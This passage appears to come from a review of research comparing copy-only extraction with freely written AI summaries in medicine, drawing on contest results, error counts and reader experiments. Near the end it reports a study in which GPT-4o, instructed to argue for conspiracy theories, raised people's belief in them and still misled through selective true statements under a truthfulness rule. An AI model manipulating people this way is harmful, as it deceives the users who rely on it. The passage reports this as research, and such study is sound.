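The organisers' sample answer to the same question, written as free text, correctly mentions the wound as part of the recovery. But it begins by saying that the man's aneurysm "was caused by the rupture" of an aneurysm, which makes no sense, because an aneurysm is a bulge in an artery and has to form before it can burst. The copied answer and the free one both got a cause wrong, and both errors were in words that a writer had added to the record.

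### Choosing sentences by number in 2026

The 2026 contest included a test of selection alone, in which a system returned only the numbers of the sentences needed for an answer. Forty-three teams submitted 198 runs across the contest's four subtasks (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*).

*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system for selecting sentences, which ran GPT-4.1 five times on each case and kept the sentences that at least three runs had chosen. It reached an F1 of 63.7 on 47 cases, with a precision of 60.2% and a recall of 67.6%, so it missed about one essential sentence in three. The highest recall among the six leading teams was 75.7%, but that team's precision was only 52.3%. Much of the winner's surplus text had some use, since its precision rises to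 77.8% if supplementary sentences count as correct.

These scores are only modestly better than the previous year's best F1 for citing essential sentences, which was 58.8, although the cases and the task were different. People also score below 100 on this kind of work. In *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022), an older test of marking the answers to questions within radiology reports, people averaged an F1 of 84.5 and the best model of the time had 63.6.

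Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, came third with an F1 of 62.9. Their system, which combined seven runs of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, drafts answers from the patient's note and then looks for the sentences they depend on. The drafting strategy in SafeLLM also writes answers first, but from memory. The winner used an older model and no draft, so the contest does not show that drafting helps.

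The best version that Arvan and colleagues tried found 81.8% of the essential sentences in their 20 development cases, but their final system found 67.0% in the 47 test cases. A hospital that tries several prompts on 20 of its own records and adopts the best one is likely to overestimate recall in the same way.

Systems did much better when they received a finished answer and had to find the sentences that supported it. The best F1 on that subtask was 81.5, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 75.9%, according to the results that Majeedi and colleagues reproduce. The gap of almost 18 points between the two subtasks is large, although they used different numbers of cases. Tracing a statement back to the record is apparently easier for a model than deciding which parts of the record are needed for an answer. If a model can only copy text, tracing its statements to the record is trivial,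 but the model must still decide which text to copy.

### Exact quotations that do not support the conclusion

Some tools use quotations as evidence for a decision instead of presenting them as the answer. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the titles and abstracts of 200 randomized trials of cancer treatments. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 to label whether each trial admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body) or both. The models gave only the label in one condition, and in the other they also had to attach an exact quotation from the abstract. They could decline to answer, and the researchers ran each condition three times.

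| Model | Labelled without a quotation | Labelled with a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% |

The models labelled a slightly smaller share of trials when they had to supply a quotation, because they declined more often and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes returned invalid output. The labels they gave remained accurate. The accuracy score, the average F1 across the possible labels, rose slightly for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and fell for Claude Opus 4.5.

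Software found the quotation word for word in the abstract in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, depending on the model. Another language model judged that the quotation supported the label for only 48.0% to 78.8% of the labels that had a quotation. For at least one model, about half of the quotations therefore did not support their labels, although most of the quotations were genuine and most of the labels were correct.

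For example, suppose an abstract says that the trial enrolled "patients with metastatic prostate cancer", and the model labels the trial as admitting metastatic disease only. The quotation shows that the trial admitted patients with metastatic disease, but not that it excluded those with localized disease. The model can infer the exclusion only because the abstract never mentions patients with localized disease, so it has no sentence to quote as support. Other abstracts might say only "advanced" cancer, which can mean that a tumour has grown into nearby tissue or that it has spread further. A model may also infer the label correctly from the treatment and then quote whichever sentence describes the patients.

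Legal and medical decisions often depend on something being absent from a document, such as a termination clause from a contract or a history of stroke from a medical record. A system that can only copy text would have to display the whole document to support the conclusion that something is missing.

The quotations were still useful as a filter. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the labels whose quotations the judge had accepted, accuracy rose, but more trials went unlabelled. An unsupported quotation is therefore a reason to send the case to a person, although the filter relies on another language model's judgment.

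### Comparisons with free generation

Ive and colleagues did not test rewriting, although SafeLLM's subtitle calls extraction "a Hallucination-Resistant Alternative to Rewriting". Their simplest comparison was a search that returned whole sections of a guideline, with a recall of up to 0.86 in answers of 174 to 258 words. The only free text in the study was the draft from memory, which they did not score. The study therefore does not show how many hallucinations extraction prevented, or whether freely written answers would have had more or fewer major omissions. *Clean & Clear* compared the chatbot only with doctors searching by hand.

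The 2025 ArchEHR-QA contest comes closer because its organisers entered their own simple baseline, which told Llama 3.3 70B to write an answer and cite the sentences it used. The table compares this baseline with KR Labs' entry, counting only essential sentences as correct.

| Measure | KR Labs | Free-text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, preliminary key | 42.0 | 30.7 |
| Overall score, final key | 38.6 | 38.1 |
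| Precision, final key | 34.3% | 65.3% |
| Recall, final key | 66.4% | 32.8% |

Kovács and colleagues reported a large lead over the baseline, which was accurate under the preliminary key, but the lead is half a point under the final key with clinicians' own answers as the reference. KR Labs cited twice the baseline's share of the essential sentences, but the baseline was almost twice as precise. The baseline's answers scored higher against the clinicians' answers on an automatic measure of factual consistency (47.0 to 27.8), while KR Labs' answers shared more medical concepts with them (42.8 to 36.7).

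This comparison can't isolate the effect of copying, because the systems used different models and many of KR Labs' answers were no longer extracts after rewriting. Fourteen of the 24 ranked systems finished ahead of KR Labs. Most teams had a model select evidence first and then write the answer, which suggests that a tool can benefit from selecting evidence carefully without restricting the final wording.

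Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, compared looser and stricter instructions by giving six open models of modest size the same 500 multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions without documents, with passages from medical textbooks, with the passages and an instruction to cite a source for every claim, and with the passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

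Models told to cite the passages still went beyond them. The researchers' software flagged 87–88% of sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported. That figure overstates hallucination, because the software compares strings of characters and can flag an accurate paraphrase. It would probably also flag a sentence that repeats the patient's symptoms from the question, since those are not in a textbook. But the researchers also found that some models cited passages that did not exist, and answered correctly from memory when the passages did not support the answer. The experiment does not show how well the models would have done if they had been forced to copy.

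Enforced copying would have struggled with many of these questions anyway. An exam question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step, and a textbook has no sentence about that patient. If a model can only copy, the reader has to apply the textbook's general statement to the particular case. Staying close to the source also doesn't ensure a correct answer. Pawlik and Deniziak found that the model Command R tended to follow the supplied passages faithfully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the search step had not retrieved the information it needed.

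## Clinicians' error counts in freely written notes and summaries

The tests of copied answers lacked a good comparison with free generation, so they can't show how many errors copying prevented. Error counts from freely written text allow an indirect estimate. Clinicians have checked thousands of model-written sentences against their sources and recorded inventions, distortions and omissions. Copying prevents inventions but not omissions, so the share of serious errors that are inventions is a rough upper limit on the share copying could prevent.

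### Errors in 450 consultation notes

Asgari and colleagues made what they believe is the largest such count. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care appointments. In nearly all the experiments, GPT-4 wrote a clinical note from each transcript, and the prompt or workflow changed between experiments. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

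The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%). They also found that the notes left out relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%). They graded a larger share of the hallucinations as major (84, or 44%) than of the omissions (286, or 17%).

Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations into four types, which copying would affect differently.

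| Type | Sentences | What the model did | Could copied text mislead in the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | Added something that nobody said | No |
| Negation | 56 | Denied a relevant fact | Sometimes, if an answer loses its question or a later correction |
| Contextual | 33 | Mixed up separate topics | Yes, through headings or order |
| Causality | 20 | Assumed a cause that nobody stated | Yes, through order or linking words |

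Copying rules out fabrications, such as an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned. False negations are harder to rule out when the source is a conversation. In one note, GPT-4 wrote "No other significant symptoms" although the patient had reported feeling tired and hot. A model that can only copy could not write that sentence, but it could copy a patient's "No, nothing like that" without the question it answered, and the reader might connect the answer with the wrong symptom.

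The other two types of error can still occur in copied text, as framing errors. GPT-4 listed one patient's missed dose of medication under past medical history, although it was part of the current problem. Copying the patient's own words under that heading would be just as misleading. In another note, GPT-4 described chest pain as "possibly stress related", a link the doctor had not made. Placing a copied remark about stress directly below the chest pain could suggest the same link.

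### A reduction of about 23%

If extraction prevented every hallucination, including the 84 major ones, and left omissions unchanged, major errors would fall by 23%, from 370 to 286. Errors of any severity would fall by only 10%, from 1,903 to 1,712.

Copying would achieve the 23% reduction only if it prevented all contextual and causality errors. If it prevented none of them, and each of the four types had the same proportion of major errors, it would prevent about 61 major hallucinations, and the reduction would be 16%.

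The estimate also combines hallucinations, counted as sentences in a note, with omissions, counted as sentences in a transcript. People often take several sentences to convey one fact. One patient answered a question about allergies with "Nothing. Yeah. Nothing. No allergies at all." If each major missing fact took up two transcript sentences on average, the 286 major omissions would represent 143 missing facts, and hallucinations would make up 37% of major errors instead of 23%.

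The totals also combine very different experiments. One set of 25 notes came from clinicians, and several others came from prompts that worked badly. The table shows how much the possible benefit of copying varied between four versions of the GPT-4 system, each tested on 25 notes.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Hallucinations as a share of major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 14% |
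| Facts listed before the note | 25 | 47 | 35% |
| Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Revised prompt with fixed fields | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The last version had only two major errors, and copying could in principle have prevented both. An earlier version with fixed fields had 61 major omissions, and changes to the prompt eliminated them all. Among other things, the new prompt told GPT-4 to include every important negative finding and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. That resembles a mandatory field, although the model could still fail to follow it. Eliminating these omissions was a much larger improvement than a copying rule could have achieved by preventing hallucinations.

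The improvement from changing prompts may be smaller with new patients. Asgari and colleagues compared prompt versions on the same consultations, so they could adjust the prompts to problems they had already seen. They also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI when they wrote the paper but declared no competing interests. The first two prompts came from the company's note-writing product, and two of its employees reviewed all the annotations and scored the impact of the errors. They had a commercial interest in showing that the revised prompts worked, and grading severity leaves room for judgment.

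### Copied speech as a clinical note

A lower error count would help little if doctors could not use the copied note. The transcripts average about 110 sentences and the notes about 29. A note made of 29 sentences copied from the conversation would include lines such as "Uh, no, it's been a dry cough", along with the questions needed to understand the answers. A doctor who wanted a conventional note would have to rewrite the copied sentences or ask a model to do so, and either could introduce new errors.

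Extraction suits a guideline or a hospital letter better, because its sentences were already written for another person to read. The 23% is therefore a change in one type of error under ideal conditions, and it doesn't predict how a product that writes consultation notes would perform.

### Listing the facts before writing the note

A possible compromise is to have the model first collect the facts and then write the note from them. Asgari and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which turned each transcript into a list of short factual statements before writing the note. This version had the most hallucinations of any in the table.

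Major hallucinations rose from 4 with the structured prompt to 25, and minor ones from 5 to 29. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47, and minor ones from 114 to 188. Asgari and colleagues considered the result too poor to justify a clinical safety assessment.

The model wrote the facts in its own words instead of extracting them verbatim, so it could introduce errors into the list and then add more when it wrote the note.

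The rise in omissions is more relevant to extraction, which depends on a similar choice of what to include. The model could not use anything it had left off the list when it wrote the note. But the structured prompt also gave detailed instructions about the note's layout and style, so the list may not explain the whole difference. Most teams in the ArchEHR-QA contest had a model select evidence before writing, so a separate selection step does not always do so much damage.

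### Discharge and emergency summaries

Summaries of written records are closer to the tasks for which designers propose extraction. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. For each stay, GPT-4 Turbo used the notes to write the narrative part of the discharge summary, which tells the next doctor what happened in hospital. Hospital physicians then checked its version and the original physician's against the notes, without knowing which was which.

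The reviewers scored the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death), with 1 meaning distress or inconvenience and 4 meaning possible permanent harm. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used the same scale in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which assessed GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Each summary condensed a single note of about 800 words.

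Both studies separated hallucinations, which have no basis in the source, from inaccuracies, which get something in the source wrong.

| Author and measure | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge: errors per summary | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge: average harm | 1.65 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Physicians, discharge: errors per summary | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
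| Physicians, discharge: average harm | 1.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, emergency: errors per summary | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, emergency: average harm | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The model's discharge summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. Omissions accounted for about four-fifths of that gap. The model hallucinated slightly less often than the physicians did, although the difference could be due to chance.

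Some of the physicians' statements counted as hallucinations may have been true. A doctor writing a discharge summary may know something that nobody entered in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will find no support for it. An extract from the notes would also omit it.

Multiplying the number of errors of each type by their average harm gives a rough measure of the total harm from that type. Omissions account for 73% of the total harm in the model's discharge summaries, and 61% in both the physicians' discharge summaries and the emergency summaries. If copying prevented every hallucination and inaccuracy, it would remove 40% of the errors in the model's discharge summaries but 27% of the harm. For the emergency summaries, it would remove 48% of the errors and 39% of the harm. These totals treat two errors that score 2 for harm as equivalent to one that scores 4, which a doctor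 might not accept.

The 27% is close to the 23% from the consultation notes, but the two have different explanations. Omissions in the consultation notes were numerous and usually minor, while in the discharge summaries they were the most common type of error and the most harmful on average. This difference is probably partly because the doctors who checked the consultation notes went through every transcript sentence, which would have turned up many small omissions.

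### The most harmful errors

The reviewers gave six errors in the model's discharge summaries a harm score of 4 or more, and five of these were omissions. Physicians made five errors that scored this high, all omissions. Copying alone doesn't prevent omissions, so it could have prevented at most one of these 11 errors.

Three errors in the emergency summaries scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of a patient's eye pressure. The third was a hallucination that scored 6, the highest in that study. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine.

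That hallucination arose partly from the design of the test. Software had blanked out parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 guessed the missing diagnosis, whereas an extract would have shown the gap. Fifteen of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations came from blanked-out text. A hospital using its own complete notes would have fewer such gaps, so the study probably overstates the benefit of copying.

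Many of the other hallucinations were about follow-up care. Eleven times, GPT-4 mentioned outpatient appointments that nobody had arranged, and seven times it added advice about when to return to the emergency department. Williams and colleagues note that such additions were often appropriate for the diagnosis. A copying rule would prevent the invented appointments, which a patient might wait for, but it would also prevent sensible advice that the doctor had forgotten to record. When Williams and colleagues stopped counting the filled-in blanks and the invented follow-up advice as errors, the share of summaries without any error rose from 33% to 47%.

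Copying would not prevent every inaccuracy. Of the ten inaccuracies in GPT-4's emergency summaries, two presented an interim plan as the final one, and another reported a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. Selection errors could produce the same mistakes in an extract if it included the earlier plan or the order but omitted what happened later.

### Physicians as a baseline

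Despite the additional errors, reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's discharge summaries about the same as that of the physicians' (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5). They found the model's summaries more concise but less comprehensive. The average score for potential harm was 0.84 for whole summaries by the model and 0.36 for those by physicians, both below the level for distress or inconvenience. The hospital stays lasted only three to six days, and summaries of longer stays might omit more.

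Similarly, clinicians who wrote consultation notes from the transcripts hallucinated slightly more than GPT-4 did with a good prompt but omitted less. Asgari and colleagues nevertheless say their best versions had fewer errors than human notes. They took the human error counts from an earlier study, in which other people did the counting.

Models do not always omit more than physicians. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays until they met a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text by other physicians. After editing, the summaries drafted by the model were at least as complete as those drafted by physicians, but contained more invented content. Copying would be more useful for a system with that balance of errors, provided that it did not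 make the summaries less complete.

### MedAgentBrief on a hospital ward

Those studies used old records, so no patient's care depended on the summaries. Stanford University (2026) reports on a pilot at Stanford Health Care in which physicians could use an AI tool's summaries for patients they were about to discharge. The tool, MedAgentBrief, is built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It drafts a summary, revises it by working through the notes in chronological order, checks the result and adds citations.

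From August to October 2025, the tool sent new drafts each night to 11 physicians on one unit. They used its text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%) and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged 88 to have no potential for harm even without editing, and one to be likely to cause moderate harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, two investigators reviewed that summary and concluded it posed no risk.

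The pilot suggests that a newer model with several rounds of checking can keep hallucinations low without a copying rule. It does not measure how much better the tool is than GPT-4 Turbo, because the patients and review methods differed. Ward physicians reported problems they noticed, while the reviewers in San Francisco searched the notes for errors.

The omission rate is probably an underestimate. In the CARE trial, clinicians working without help noticed only about half of the omissions. The Stanford physicians also gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the 100 summaries may include too few of the bad ones.

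The researchers told TechTarget that some summaries left out plans for stable chronic conditions, while others did not fully convey that a diagnosis was uncertain or that doctors were considering alternatives. Some included the information but should have given it more emphasis. Copying could help with uncertainty, because a copied "possible pneumonia" keeps the word "possible", but it would not help if the model failed to select the sentence that mentions a competing diagnosis.

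The researchers say that the physicians could identify these omissions and that none changed immediate decisions about care. This is reassuring for doctors who already know the patient, but a doctor who receives the discharge summary later and has never met the patient is less likely to notice an omission.

### Other evidence from newer systems

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on a summary tool built into a medical records system. Most of the comments were positive. Here too, the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than hallucinations. But one hallucination changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe". Copying the original sentence would have prevented this error, which could lead a doctor to choose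 the wrong treatment.

Models that write freely can also choose facts well when they have very little space. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, studied the single sentence that emergency doctors use to introduce a patient. Emergency physicians compared sentences written by a model and by physicians for 99 visits, without knowing who had written each one, and rated the model's higher for accuracy and completeness. Extraction is poorly suited to this task because the sentence combines facts from different notes, and the record may not contain a sentence that already combines them.

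Models still hallucinate, however. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians counted hallucinations in discharge instructions that models wrote from an account of the patient's hospital stay. They found 36 in GPT-5's instructions, 29 in those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 15 in those of Gemma 3 4B. The totals do not account for how much each model wrote, and GPT-5 scored higher than Llama for relevance.

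Training Llama to imitate instructions written by clinicians nearly doubled its hallucinations, from 29 to 57. This is probably because clinicians include things they know from elsewhere, so the model learns to add details that its source does not contain. Seethakantha and colleagues then used software to flag unsupported content, had the model revise its text, and trained it further to prefer the revised version. This cut the hallucinations from 29 to 15.

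The improvement came entirely from a drop in unsupported additions, from 21 to seven. Statements that contradicted the source remained at eight. Enforced copying would have prevented the model from writing any of the 15 remaining hallucinations, but the experiment shows that developers can remove about half of a small model's hallucinations and still let it write freely.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, and current models may make fewer errors of every kind. If hallucinations fall faster than omissions, limiting models to copying will prevent a smaller share of the harm.

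### Counting what is missing

All these estimates depend on the number of omissions, which is hard to establish. A reviewer can check whether a statement in a summary is a hallucination by looking for support in the source, but to find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole source and decide what the summary should have included.

Reviewers using the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, rate a summary instead of counting its errors. The nine items include accuracy, organisation and brevity. For omissions, the item is "Thorough", a five-point rating of whether the summary covers all the patient's pertinent issues. A summary could miss a critical fact and still score well, as it could with a coverage target below 100%.

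Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, tested the instrument with seven physicians, who made 779 evaluations of summaries. Agreement was high, at 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had told models to produce some bad summaries, and raters agree more easily when summaries differ widely in quality. Several of the researchers worked for Epic, which sells electronic health record software.

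Thoroughness scores fell as the source notes got longer, and physicians' scores for the same summary varied more. A typical patient's notes were about 3,000 words long, much shorter than many hospital records. Physicians may therefore disagree most about omissions in summaries of long records, which are the summaries doctors most need.

The instrument also has a "Synthesized" item, which is for rating whether the summary reflects an understanding of the patient's status. A set of copied sentences would probably score poorly on it, however well the model had chosen them. A hospital that compares extraction with free generation should therefore look at each item's score instead of relying on the total.

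*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) measured disagreement more directly by having 31 clinicians each review the same 30 summaries of modified discharge letters. The clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary. They reported missing information in 15.6% of their answers, irrelevant details in 4.8% and hallucinations in 3.1%.

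The clinicians often disagreed about which answers had these problems. Their agreement was 0.20 for missing information and 0.24 for hallucinations, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The similar scores are surprising, since hallucinations might seem much easier to verify. In one case, a letter listed vitamin D among the patient's drugs on admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". The clinicians disagreed about whether this was a hallucination. An extract with both lists would have shown the discrepancy, but not whether a doctor had stopped the drug or forgotten to list it.

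Part of the disagreement came from the instructions. Deschepper found that clinicians interpreted requests such as "show temporary medication" differently, so they expected different things in a complete answer. Preferences also varied with the reader's job. In the San Francisco study of discharge summaries, hospital physicians preferred other physicians' versions to the model's by 52% to 32%, while physicians at nursing facilities, who receive such summaries, were almost evenly divided (42% to 41%). The nursing-facility physicians also rated the model's versions as clearly more concise, so they may have valued brevity more than the missing details.

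Judging each omission by its effect on a decision is one way to reduce disagreement. MED-OMIT, a method for summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, divides a conversation into facts and identifies those missing from the summary. A language model then estimates how much each fact matters to the list of possible diagnoses. This comes close to defining harm as the result of a changed decision, but it can underrate facts that affect only treatment. For example, a penicillin allergy affects which antibiotics are safe for a patient with pneumonia, but it may not affect the diagnosis.

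In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians instead write a fixed list of key facts that a summary must contain, and a panel of language models checks whether they are there. The study found that the panel could reliably reproduce physicians' judgments about whether a fact was present. This makes it practical to check many summaries in the same way, but the score depends on the clinicians' list, much as a coverage guarantee depends on its labels.

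## Experiments on how readers respond to selected or incomplete text

A mistake in a summary does less harm if the reader notices and corrects it. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors do this. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with a model's draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

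In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors failed to correct an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and the average was just over 13, so the four were about equally hard to catch. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study doesn't measure how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

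Researchers disagree about whether omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* asserts that they are. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the doctors Biro tested caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. Biro's test used four faulty drafts, which is too few to settle the question, and the doctors missed most errors of both kinds.

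### Errors that survive a doctor's review

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

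Time pressure probably makes detection worse. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, ten resident physicians had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. They changed the meaning of the model's drafts less than that of physicians' drafts (2.4% versus 4.9%), and more invented content remained in the model's drafts afterwards. Senior physicians put the difference in invented content at about one point on a 10-point scale and the model's advantage in completeness at three points.

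William Small, who led that study, warned of "automation bias", a tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, in an interview for *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review). But the residents did not know which drafts came from the model, so they can't have trusted those drafts simply because a machine wrote them. Fluent writing and the three-minute limit are more likely explanations.

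Doctors miss many omissions even when they are asked to look for them and have more time. In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who worked without help to compare summaries with their sources found about half of the omissions, taking an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

All these experiments used freely written text. A doctor who reads an extract has no invented facts to catch, but may be just as likely to miss an omission. A direct test would give some doctors a complete extract and others the same extract without one decisive fact, then compare their decisions. No such randomized trial seems to have been published. UCLA has registered a larger trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, which assigns 284 outpatient physicians to either a summary tool or their usual way of working for 90 days. Its stated goal is to reduce their mental workload,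 so it may not show how often they overlook missing facts.

In an economics experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people guessed a number that another player could reveal or hide. Players tended to hide unfavourable numbers, and guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden unless they received repeated feedback. This gives some reason for concern, because a doctor who never learns that a summary left something out gets no such feedback.

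### True statements that mislead

Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering". In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone selling a car that twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, the seller avoids the question by truthfully saying that it drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

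In the main test, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth more than $60 million for commercial development but only $36–44 million for ordinary housing. The buyer planned to develop it commercially, and the owners asked whether this was the plan. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and others made true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

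| Buyer's answer | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the owner would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated once the owner knew the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading truth lowered the owners' price by $7.2 million, or 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. The lie lowered it by $8.4 million, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally before they learned of the buyer's plan.

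The owners had asked a direct question and did not notice that the buyer had answered a different one. A copied answer can cause the same mistake. If a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to an anaesthetic, the model might copy "Tolerated the 2019 operation well" but not the report of a reaction in 2023. The copied sentence is accurate and on the right subject, so the doctor may stop looking.

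The buyers wanted to deceive, and the researchers had coached them, whereas a model that picks the wrong sentence may do so by accident. Accidental selections should mislead less often than answers designed to mislead, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly a true statement can mislead than of how often copied text will.

If false statements are banned, someone who wants to mislead can still do so with true ones, which people may find easier to justify. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 online participants imagined selling the car. Half chose between the truth and a lie, and 55% lied. The other half chose between the truth and the misleading answer about the cold weather, and 71% misled the buyer, although the lie offered a better chance of a sale (80% against 60%). Participants also rated the misleading answer as much more ethical than the lie.

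Harvard found Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paltering paper, responsible for research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. Her collaborators have used the website Many Co-Authors to report who collected the data for their joint work. Three of her four co-authors on that paper say she did not collect the data for either of these experiments, and the fourth does not know.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with and without a rule against false statements in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue that the theory was true. Belief rose by 11.9 points on average. In a separate group of 818 people, the researchers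 also told the model to use only accurate arguments. Belief rose by 4.55 points among the half who spoke to a model arguing for the theory.

The rule therefore removed more than half of the effect, partly because the model failed to carry out the task in about 15% of the conversations, where it did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the original. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering, meaning that it stressed suggestive facts and left out context. Automatic fact-checking still rated 5.9% of its claims as false, so true statements may not account for the whole effect. An extraction tool also can't compose an argument or respond to a reader's doubts, which should make it less persuasive than a chatbot.

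### Changes of tone in summaries

Other researchers have compared the impression a summary gives with that of its source, without testing readers. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

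Most of these changes were moderate. The most common change was from positive to neutral in reviews and from negative to neutral in interviews. Complete reversals between positive and negative made up at most 4% of any model's summaries. The models were old or small (GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini). A text near the border between two labels can also change label without much change in tone, so the 21.86% does not measure the share of summaries that would mislead someone.

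Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared framing in summaries by 27 models and by human writers. Framing here means emphasis and omission that shape how a reader interprets an event. Experts labelled 320 examples, and a panel of models labelled 15,499 more. The models' summaries often contained more framing than the human ones, particularly on science and public health. Human summaries are also selective, so the comparison suggests that models make an existing problem worse.

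Both studies examined free generation. Copying would prevent a model from replacing a neutral word with an alarming one, but the model could still change the tone by leaving out a review's only complaint or by reordering passages. *JANUS* (2026), a test of whether models mislead with true facts, cites earlier experiments in which the order of arguments affected how important people considered them. A tool that displays passages in their original order prevents the model from choosing the order, though the most important passage may then come last.

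### Excerpts for competing answers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers judge a selection better when they also see the case for another answer. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that they had not read in full. Writers who knew the texts had prepared one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make participants more accurate, but reading excerpts that people had selected from the text did.

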